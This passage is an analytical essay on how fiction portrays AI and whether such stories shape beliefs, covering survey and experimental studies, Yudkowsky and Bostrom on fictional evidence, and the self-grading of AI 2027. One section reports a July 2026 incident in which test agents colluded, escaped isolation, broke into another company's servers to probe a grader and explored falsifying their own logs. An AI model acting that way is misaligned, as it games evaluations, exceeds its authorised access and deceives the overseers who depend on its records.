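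Both samples also leave out most of the world. In the Japanese study, 55 works came from Japan, 52 from the United States and six from Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic, while the remaining two were released worldwide. The language model's sample presumably favours the works that people have written about most, and much of that writing is in English. The Royal Society's press release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat who is typical of the friendlier machines in Japanese fiction. That comparison fits the friendliness scores, but one character is not enough to generalise about a country. These studies are hardly any use for understanding fiction from China, India, Africa or Latin America.

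### Bodies, minds and sudden revolts

The press release announced a longer report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. It came from four workshops that the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held with CFI in 2017 and 2018. More than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians, discussed the English-speaking West, particularly Britain. Their conclusions are informed opinion, based on little quantitative evidence. They thought stories about AI give it a body too often, go to extremes of hope or fear, and lack variety in their authors, their characters and the kinds of AI they show.

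The report offers several reasons why so many fictional machines have humanlike bodies. People take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, and have pictured gods and demons in roughly human form too. Fictional machines often do work that people used to do, so writers imagine metal versions of those people. Film and television also need something to show on screen. Machines with bodies usually have a sex as well, and the Royal Society complains that the result is often a caricature, such as the hugely muscled Terminator or the conventionally beautiful Ava.

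A body also confines the machine to one place at a time, so somebody can lock Ava in an apartment or push a screwdriver into M3GAN's head. Software can run in many places at once, and viewers who have learned to look for a single robot may not think about copies.

Many stories also mislead by treating consciousness as the moment when a machine becomes dangerous. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August and starts a nuclear war. Viewers might conclude that they needn't worry until a machine becomes conscious. But the argument that a machine would resist being switched off applies to any machine with a goal and some way of acting on it. Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without its machinery being conscious.

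Giving Skynet's awakening an exact date also makes the disaster sudden. The world is ordinary at 2.13 a.m. and doomed soon afterwards, which suits a plot about stopping a war. If a town slowly forgets how to work its own dam, there is no such minute, and so no obvious scene to show as the turning point.

It is harder to judge how much these stories focus on hostile AI. The studies that covered many works found less hostility than the genre's reputation suggests, but campaigners who wanted to discuss other dangers found that the Terminator kept coming up. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first raised AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She says people tend to imagine a powerful AI as having a "Machiavellian soul".

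Both can be right, because the studies give a forgotten novel the same weight as a hit film. Suppose nine stories about AI have friendly machines and reach a million people each, while a tenth has a killer robot and reaches 100 million. Hostile machines then appear in only 10% of the stories but 92% of the readings and viewings. Editors illustrating an article will choose a picture that readers recognise, which probably widens the gap.

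The evidence is stronger that loss of control is a common theme, whether or not the machine is hostile. A speaker at the first workshop presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control kept coming up in films about AI. Members of the British public raised the same concern when the Royal Society asked them about machine learning in health care, marketing and policing.

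Many works break these habits. The Royal Society mentions "The Machine Stops", where the AI is spread throughout the underground world, and Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), whose AI lives in a mainframe and can take on male or female personalities. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds run society. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about people's relationships with AIs that look like animals. All of these are written fiction rather than films, which may help explain why they differ.

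### The risks that rarely get a plot

In the summer of 2020, interviewers asked 25 academics who work on AI or its future which stories about AI dominate and which are missing. The academics thought most stories present AI either as a threat or as a miracle cure. They brought up *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. They thought there were too few of the duller stories about the software that runs farms, sorts the post and manages supply chains, and about the companies that profit from it, and one expected the future to have more to do with Google than with killer robots.

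The interviewers didn't check these opinions about stories against a sample of real ones. Some of the academics also had their own reasons for calling superintelligence a distraction. One scientist dismissed the fear of AI by arguing that these systems could do only narrow, well-defined tasks, which was a better argument in 2020 than it is now. Still, the interviewees' list of gaps is sensible.

Bias is perhaps the hardest risk to turn into a story, because it is hard to see in what happens to any one person. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally qualified, apply for a job, and a program picks 200 of the men but only 150 of the women for interviews. The unfairness is obvious from these totals, but 800 of the 850 rejected women would have been rejected even at the men's rate. If a film follows one rejected woman, there is a 94% chance that the bias made no difference to her.

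In Chen Qiufan's "The Golden Elephant", a story in *AI 2041*, a family in Mumbai joins an insurance scheme that monitors its customers' behaviour and adjusts their premiums. When the daughter grows fond of a boy from a lower caste, the premium goes up. The program has learned from its data that people like him come with higher risks, although nobody programmed it to consider caste. The rising premium lets the reader see a statistical pattern interfere directly with two people's lives.

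Stories have covered surveillance better. In Dave Eggers's *The Circle*, a social media company builds a world around online approval. Shinichi Hoshi's "Voice Net" described something similar as early as 1970, with an AI that runs through the telephone network and makes recommendations to people in their buildings. Osawa and colleagues, who include the novelist Satoshi Hase, particularly recommend Hase's *Beatless*, in which AI works as infrastructure that monitors people and predicts what they will do. The most visible part of that AI is Lacia, who looks like a woman and can influence people through their reactions to her. The story treats her humanlike body as a tool for persuasion.

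These infrastructure stories may be getting more common. The study includes none from before 1970. In its table of dates, 11 of the 29 AIs from after 1995 are of this type, and seven are of the human type. The paper's text gives a different total for the same period, so the trend is only rough.

Job loss appears often, but usually in the background. The workmen who smash the Robots in *R.U.R.* get only a few lines, and they matter mainly because people respond by arming the Robots. Job loss is the main subject of Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), in which managers and engineers run the automated factories and nearly everybody else has lost their useful work. Another of Chen's stories in *AI 2041* follows companies that find new jobs for workers displaced by AI. Unemployment develops over years and has no obvious climax, so it may suit a novel or a television series better than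 a two-hour film.

Fewer stories show developers racing each other, perhaps because the race is usually over before the story begins. When *Colossus* opens, the Americans and the Russians have both already built their machines. *R.U.R.* comes closest to examining competition, since Busman can explain why a factory that doesn't buy Robots will go out of business. To show a race properly, a film would need at least two companies, each run by people with reasons for hurrying that the audience could share. It would then be hard to say whose fault the ending was, and that difficulty is why such a risk is called structural.

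Films often show concentrated power, but they tend to give it to one strange man. A viewer of *Ex Machina* can easily conclude that Nathan was the wrong person to own such a company, and never wonder whether anyone should have that much power and answer to so few people.

The popular film *WALL-E* (2008) shows people gradually becoming dependent on machines. A small robot left to clean up a ruined Earth finds a living plant, while humans have spent centuries on a spaceship where machines carry them around in floating chairs and take care of everything. Nobody forced them into the chairs. When the captain wants to go home, the ship's autopilot, which has a red lens much like HAL's, follows an old secret order and tries to stop him. The chairs are a good warning about dependence, but the film's last half-hour turns to a mutiny by the machine.

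### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. People soon called the day the news sank in "Skynet Day", according to WTOP News' *For some, so-called ‘Skynet Day’ came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The article compares the event with HAL's lip-reading and with the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that learn to open a door, but adds that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

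There is now enough evidence to check such comparisons. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the program that marked the test worked, rather than to steal the answers.

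This matches the literal-obedience plot quite closely. The score stood for skill, just as the number of bottles stood for profit in Wiener's factory. A mistake in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so those agents couldn't pass through skill. They looked for another way to pass, which happened to involve Hugging Face.

Other conventions fit too. The agents got out of a sealed-off environment, as Ava did. They conferred among themselves, as Colossus and Guardian did, although Colossus had asked for permission. They also looked into ways of falsifying the records of their own actions, which is comparable to M3GAN's missing video logs. The ignored warning fits as well, since researchers had been warning about something of the kind for years.

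The agents' motives don't fit the revolt plot. METR doesn't describe any hatred of people or plan to rule them, and self-preservation doesn't seem to have driven the attack. Some agents ran experiments that might have ruined their own chances of passing in order to get information for the others, which is nearly the opposite of HAL's behaviour. We can explain what the agents did without settling whether they were conscious.

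The events of July 2026 also had no main character. They involved 1,200 pieces of software concerned with a test, which would be hard to dramatize faithfully. Stories about AI rarely focus on a group like this. Osawa and colleagues scored the fictional AIs they studied on how far they act in groups, and no type averaged above 0.28, while the human type averaged 0.01. They suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence made up of many simpler ones. Čapek's Robots revolt in large numbers, but the audience follows the few with names.

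It would also lack the scene in which somebody explains the plan. HAL tells Bowman about the lip-reading, but METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to work through, so they relied heavily on AI, which they admit was often unreliable. METR also depended on OpenAI for its data and let the company redact confidential material, so its account of the motive is the best available but not beyond doubt.

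Whether people lost control is debatable. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing, just as anyone who checked the dam in that wet week could have opened its gates. Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people didn't lose control, because regaining it was neither impossible nor, on that scale, extremely costly. The velociraptors, which got past a door people had relied on, are therefore a better comparison than Skynet.

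The incident also weakens a conclusion in *SciFi-Benchmark*. Sermanet and colleagues gave language models a set of rules and asked them to judge possible decisions, and the best results agreed with people 95.8% of the time. They infer that modern AI understands what people mean, so the plot in which a machine misreads its instructions is out of date and Bostrom's paperclip scenario is unlikely. But some of the agents in July recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. A model may be good at saying what people would want it to do and still not do it, just as Wiener's bottle machine could understand its owner perfectly and keep making bottles.

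### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics say that dramatic stories about the end of humanity distract people from the harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee has also warned policymakers against being distracted by exaggerated fears of apocalypse, although it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

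There is a good case that stories about AI uprisings draw attention away from other harms. A parliamentary committee that spends three of its ten hearings on superintelligence has seven left for everything else, however worried its members are. Uprisings are also easier to picture, because films have given them a plot and famous images. The evidence that an interview program is unfair is only a table of results, so the problem may go unnoticed and never be fixed.

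A focus on future risks may also suit AI companies, which would probably rather discuss what their future products might do than what their present ones are doing, especially if it makes the products sound immensely powerful. A Scientific American article that sides with the critics argues that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or industry-funded academics, and that a lot of it is hype. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes critics' related claim that what it calls "strong" narratives, including stories of superintelligence and conscious machines, hide political motives as well as current harms.

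Which risks seem most important also depends on where people live. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries decide that extinction is the most important risk. It cites misinformation that spread in Kenya before today's chatbots existed. People living through that could reasonably resent hearing that the real danger hasn't arrived yet.

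One reply is that a danger can deserve attention even if it is unlikely. The principle, summed up in the title of *Big bang, low bar*, is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject altogether, but it doesn't show that the subject takes no time or attention away from other problems. A critic could accept the principle and still want more hearings about interview programs.

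In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether one worry about AI drives out another. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans beforehand so that they couldn't change the question to suit the results. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were.

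People who saw catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but remained about as worried about present harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about immediate risks than about extinction. These results count against the critics' view that such headlines distract individuals from present harms. The evidence is more convincing than it would be if the headlines had not affected people's worries at all.

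It also helps that Hoes and Gilardi don't seem to have wanted a result that would please people who worry about extinction. A commentary on the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom" and says that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. Its title makes the broader claim that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. This is plausible, since someone who comes to distrust a technology for one reason may well look for more, but three experiments with headlines can't show that it usually happens.

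The study tested headlines, which take a few seconds to read, while a film lasts two hours. Participants in every group may have seen a dozen films about killer robots before they read any news about AI, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect those films had already had. It also asked people about their concern, which isn't scarce in the way that hearings, research money and front-page space are. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

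The experiments count against the charge as a claim about what readers worry about, but leave it open as a claim about how institutions spend their time. They also don't test a more specific complaint about films, which is that a film could leave people just as worried as before but watching for the wrong danger. The Pentagon official who reassured Stuart Russell about Skynet took a warning about AI seriously enough to answer it, but he addressed the danger in the film instead of the one in the warning.

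## Can an invented story be a reason to believe anything?

The Pentagon official who reassured Stuart Russell about Skynet presumably didn't think *The Terminator* was true, and he wasn't unusual in bringing it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the AI-box experiment, found that people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time when he talked about advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2007) argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that these stories are bad places to start, even for people who know they are invented.

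### Stories have no probabilities

A forecaster can spread her belief over several outcomes or admit that she doesn't know, but a novelist has to choose one outcome. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a hero who boards an alien spaceship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Few people would read much fiction written this way, so writers pick one weapon, and their readers don't learn how unsure the writer was.

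People then refer to all these choices together by a short name, such as "the *Matrix* scenario", and ask whether it will happen. Yudkowsky thinks this skips most of the evidence the claim needs, and he explains why in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the idea that AIs will put people into capsules as a 100-bit claim, so the odds against it start at about $2^{100}$ to one, or a 1 followed by 30 zeros. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are still four to one against. Another seven bits make the claim 97% likely. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the idea worth discussing, but a film can get people to discuss it without any evidence. The 100 is only for illustration, since nobody has counted the assumptions in *The Matrix*, but the argument works with a much smaller number.

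Yudkowsky also noticed people asking whether AI hadn't "led to" nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use about a real country. He once made a similar mistake when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to argue that brain implants wouldn't make people much more powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character wasn't real. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not have included Vinge's own best forecast. A story can therefore be evidence of what its author expects, but only weak evidence, because authors also want a good plot.

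Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already explained how good-story bias could arise. If our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, dramatic scenarios will feel familiar and so seem more likely than they are. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning or a successor. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He recommends giving dull scenarios more credence and exciting ones less.

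One danger in Bostrom's own paper would make a bad film because it has no villain and could take a very long time. In this scenario, digital minds that spend time on play, or on anything else without economic value, gradually lose out to minds that only work, until nothing we care about is left.

Bostrom presents good-story bias as a supposition, and he admits that research on how people misjudge risks is ambiguous. He thinks correcting for the bias might raise our estimate of the total risk of extinction, because we would give more weight to the endings nobody films. The bias is therefore a reason to doubt particular scenarios, but not to worry less about the overall risk.

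### More detail, less probability

"The dam bursts" is at least as likely as "the dam bursts at night after a week of rain, because the mayor let a program skip the signatures", since every flood that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Yet the longer one is easier to believe because it gives the flood a cause and lets us picture it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required an extra event.

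The loss adds up quickly. Suppose a plot needs ten independent steps, each of them 80% likely. The chance that all ten happen is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. A careful reader could check every step, correctly find each one likely, and come away believing a story with odds of about eight to one against it. Even if each step were 90% likely, the whole plot would have only a 35% chance.

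In practice, the steps are seldom independent. A mayor who skips signatures probably skips inspections too, so the failures will occur together more often than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. A dam can also fail in more than one way. If five unrelated plots each have an 11% chance of happening and each ends in a flood, the chance of at least one flood is about 44%. So the fact that any particular story is unlikely is a poor reason to think the dam is safe.

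### Does looking like a film count against a danger?

If film-makers choose dangers for their drama, we can learn almost nothing about whether a danger is real from its appearance in a film. Believers therefore get little support from such films, but sceptics also can't dismiss a danger because films show it, since plenty of films show real dangers such as epidemics, shipwrecks and wars.

Eden complains that critics of the idea of superintelligence often attack the plots of films instead of researchers' hypotheses. Some have even attributed those plots to writers who had tried to distance themselves from such stories. Showing that software is unlikely to come to hate humanity refutes Skynet, but not the argument about a merely indifferent machine.

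The sceptics have a fair point about some believers. If a person worries about killer robots only because she has seen so many of them in fiction, realising that should make her less confident. She would then have no reason for her belief, but she wouldn't have a reason to believe the opposite either.

### What a plot can do

Invented cases settle some questions. Galileo used one to show, without dropping anything, that the belief that heavier things fall faster contradicts itself. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the belief were true, the light stone would slow the heavy one down, but the two together would also fall faster than the heavy one alone, because they weigh more.

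A story about AI can work in the same way. In the paper that warns about good-story bias, Bostrom tells a very short one. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a machine can't harm people by doing what they tell it. The example doesn't have to be real, but it has to be coherent. Bostrom says openly that he is assuming the machine has the power to do this, while a more entertaining version might have hidden the assumption behind a good scene.

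*The Matrix* fails this test. Its machines farm human bodies for electricity, and Eden says that a potato generates as much and costs far less to farm. Machines might still enslave people for some other purpose, but the film doesn't explain why they would.

A story can also reveal an assumption that readers didn't know they were making. When the robots in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" take away the kitchen knives, most readers discover they had assumed the robots' directive would let people take their own risks. Their dismay is real even though the robots are invented, so the story gives them some evidence about what they want. It doesn't give them evidence about whether an engineer would ever write such a directive, or whether a machine would follow it so relentlessly. The author also chooses which assumptions to expose, so Williamson's readers may question the directive without asking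 how the robots became impossible to stop.

Another defence is that critics misread the stories. Hermann (2020), in *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, argues that AI in fiction is often a metaphor for relations between people, and that treating it as a forecast is a mistake. This reading fits *R.U.R.* well, since the Robots can stand for human workers and Čapek said that men interested him more than Robots did. It would be wrong to fault the play because nobody makes workers out of artificial flesh.

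Hermann's argument protects *R.U.R.* from that criticism, but it also makes the play useless as evidence about machines. On that reading, the play makes a claim about people, which audiences can compare with the employers and customers they know. But the metaphor doesn't account for the whole play. Busman's remark that a factory without Robots will go under is about competition, and it applies whether the cheap labour comes from people or machines. Some stories also aren't metaphors. Wiener used his bottle factory to make a point about actual machines.

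### *AI 2027*, a story with dates

In April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI might develop. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing all the company's programming to superintelligence. In one of the two endings, an AI kills nearly everybody. Readers included the US vice-president, J. D. Vance.

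The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, introduced *AI 2027* as a story that he hoped would "rhyme with reality". He and his co-authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, which is also how many novelists work. But they called the result their best guess and gave it numbers and dates. One co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, was more cautious in *Introducing AI 2027*. He suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly about four times in five. Yudkowsky says stories leave out this sort of information, and here too it came from outside the story.

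In February 2026, two of the authors, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, marked their own work in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario, so that a score of 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
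| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The valuation took six months from April instead of two, about a third of the forecast pace. Overall, the authors estimated that the quantitative measures progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

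In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence happens about 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing those figures by 65% gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors thought mattered less than what the systems could do, so they averaged by category. To their credit, this made the scenario look worse than counting every prediction equally, which would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%. They also had two possible grades for the length of programming task that AI could complete with 80% reliability. Progress was 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had shared, which contained an error, and 1.04 times the pace of a central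 trajectory from their own model.

Their estimate of how much AI speeds up software research was even harder to grade. They had set the starting point too high, in an estimate made before a trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. They thought that by the end of 2025 the speed-up had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. In a reply to a reader, one of them at the AI Futures Project said there had been real progress and the grade was arguably too harsh.

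In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70–90%. It had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and so the miss on SWE-bench, so the new score doesn't simply mean that AI had sped up. The project also reported newer misses. In the scenario, China's government merged the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, which hadn't happened as far as the project knew. Its biggest error was about how important the public would think AI was, though it wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey to measure this. It may be right about the survey, but anyone who grades their own predictions will be tempted to look harder for faults in the measures that went against them.

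An outside examiner would help, although the authors have published a spreadsheet that lets other people check their marking. People writing a story weren't the only ones to overestimate the SWE-bench score. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected it to reach 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey, but the AI Futures Project helped to write it, so it isn't a fully independent comparison.

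Even a perfect grade for 2025 would be little evidence for how the story ends. Some of the early predictions were easy, and the authors admit that one passage, about how companies train their models, was already true when they published it. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that benchmarks and revenue can be checked now, but claims about whether a model is aligned can't be until something goes badly wrong. The story also has two endings, one in which people die and one in which they live. Both follow from the same 2025, so a grade for that year can't help us tell which is more likely.

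### From possible to probable

A good plot can show that something is possible and describe how it would happen. Wiener's bottle factory did this in 1964, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. But nobody could have used the story to predict what year such a thing would happen, or how often.

Evidence about probability and timing has to come from outside the story. Someone who reads about the dam can go to the control room and see whether anybody still signs for the gates, but she will need the rainfall records to find out how likely a flood is this year.

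## Do warning stories change what audiences think?

A story can persuade people without giving them good reasons. Campaigners who pay for films rely on this to some extent, and critics who blame *The Terminator* for the public's fear of AI assume that it has already happened. Even if people who watch a lot of science fiction are more afraid of AI, that wouldn't prove either side right. The films may have frightened them, but anxious people may also enjoy frightening films, or another factor, such as age, may explain both.

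An experiment avoids this problem by assigning people at random to see different material. The groups then differ, on average, only in what the researchers showed them. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the material is probably the cause. But showing a thousand people a two-hour film is much harder than showing them a photograph, so researchers have often settled for showing very little.

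### What science-fiction viewers think of AI

Surveys strongly suggest that many people are uneasy about AI. Cave and Coughlan's *Scary Robots* asked a nationally representative sample of people in Britain about eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. People knew the ones about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the survey as finding that a strong majority of the eight stories caused more concern than excitement. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, but the figure doesn't show whether they got this idea from films or elsewhere.

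Fear of AI also has sources other than fiction. Euronews (2026) reports a more recent survey in which four in ten people said that AI has more disadvantages than advantages. Bobby Duffy of King's College London, one of its authors, says people are particularly worried about entry-level jobs, a worry they can have without ever seeing a film about a robot uprising.

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked people how often they watched science fiction. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later, so they could see whose opinions had changed. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, funding research with public money and banning it.

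People who watched more science fiction were no more or less favourable to AI than others, and the amount they watched didn't predict how their opinions changed. They were also no more likely to mention AI's dangers when the researchers asked what first came to mind. About 11% of people mentioned science fiction in their answers, but only 35 of the 1,936 mentioned the Terminator or Skynet, and ten mentioned HAL or *2001*.

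The picture changed when Brewer and colleagues combined science-fiction viewing with other habits. Their model predicted these levels of support in the second round:

| Other habit | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

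Watching science fiction was associated with more support for AI among people who followed the news, and with less among people who liked to talk about technology. The researchers suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made the menacing plots look exaggerated, while people tended to dwell on those plots in conversation. They had predicted the pattern for news but not for conversation, so their explanation for conversation is more of a guess. Together, these combinations explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support. The question about viewing also treated all science fiction alike, so the effects of films such as *WALL-E* and *The Terminator* could have cancelled each other out.

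Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020. People who believed that entertainment shows AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as a tool of surveillance or a threat to jobs. Films may shape these expectations, but the influence could run the other way, because people who already expect a robot apocalypse will find *The Terminator* more realistic.

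Surveys like these also have trouble detecting an influence that affects nearly everyone. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 poll for CBS News in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If almost everyone knows the plot, comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch a little may show little difference, even if the plot has affected them all.

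### A label, a question and a picture

Opponents of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which showed *Slaughterbots* to delegates in Geneva, have accused it of scaring people with its name. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested this accusation and described the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. She surveyed 1,000 US citizens about letting machines choose targets. Half answered questions about "autonomous weapons", and the other half answered the same questions about "killer robots".

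The label made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% strongly opposed them. Carpenter concludes that people fear killer robots because the robots are scary, whatever anyone calls them. But with 500 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so her test could have missed a small effect, such as a label that changed the views of three people in a hundred. From her conversations with campaigners, she thinks they chose the name mainly to attract journalists, which seems to have worked.

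Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tried reminding people of films, in an experiment they describe on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about their research. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a number of popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first. If thinking about the Terminator makes people more hostile to such weapons, this half should have been more hostile than the other.

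Overall, the order of the questions made no difference. It mattered only for people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They were already more opposed to autonomous weapons, and were more opposed still if they had just gone through the list of films. Young and Carpenter infer that killer-robot stories affect a subculture of fans but not the general public. They add that few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

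Young and Carpenter could decide who answered the film questions first, but not who had spent years watching science fiction. Fans' greater opposition to armed robots is therefore a correlation, and fans may differ from other people in many ways. The experiment also tested only the effect of a reminder. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at fifteen and has distrusted armed robots ever since would give the same answer with or without the reminder, and would be counted as evidence that the film had no effect.

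*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that used pictures. It was part of the first round of the survey that Brewer and colleagues later analysed, so the two studies are less independent than they look. All 1,936 people read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both. One group saw pictures of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, a second saw friendly-looking personal robots, a third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, and a fourth saw no pictures. Everyone then answered the questions about supporting AI.

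The menacing pictures had no detectable effect by themselves, and the text had a small one. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one, but neither group differed reliably from people who had read no such sentence. Pictures did matter when combined with text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read about the end of humanity beside pictures of Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence beside pictures of Alexa and Siri.

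That gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups, each with only about 120 people. Still, the result fits the way people usually see these pictures, which is above an article about AI. If the article is already alarming, a picture of the Terminator may make it a little more so. The experiment measured only support for AI, so it can't show whether the picture helped anyone understand the danger the article described.

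### Watching a whole film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of an entire film, although one that is friendly to robots. They randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. After excluding people who dropped out or already knew one of the films, they had 56 participants, who answered questions about robots that care for the elderly straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

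The robot film gave people a clearer idea of what such a robot could do. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored a full point higher for clarity than the other group, and almost all of that difference remained two weeks later. But they were only 0.16 points more willing to use such a robot right after the film and 0.12 points more willing two weeks later, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

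Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of a technology, because they found an indirect path from the film to willingness. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more of a feeling that robots fitted the person's own life and principles, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying these gives

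$$1.00 \times 0.38 \times 0.79 \approx 0.30$$

so the path appears to account for a rise of 0.30 points.

But only the first step in this path is experimental, because the researchers randomized which film people saw, not whether they felt that robots suited them. Some students may have felt this and wanted to use a robot because they already liked robots. The estimated rise through this path is also larger than the 0.16 points the researchers found overall, so the film's other influences on willingness must have added up to about −0.14. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot may put some people off. With so few participants, the researchers couldn't have detected a modest overall effect in either direction.

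A warning film might work similarly, by giving people a clear picture of a danger to judge for themselves. Appel and colleagues expect that stories about the dangerous results of human pride might produce more negative attitudes. They also review experiments in which people read stories containing true and false information and later used both to answer questions about the real world. Readers relied on the information less if the story had a fantastical setting. If this applies to stories about AI, people should absorb more information, both true and false, from a plot set in an ordinary office than from the same plot set on a spaceship.

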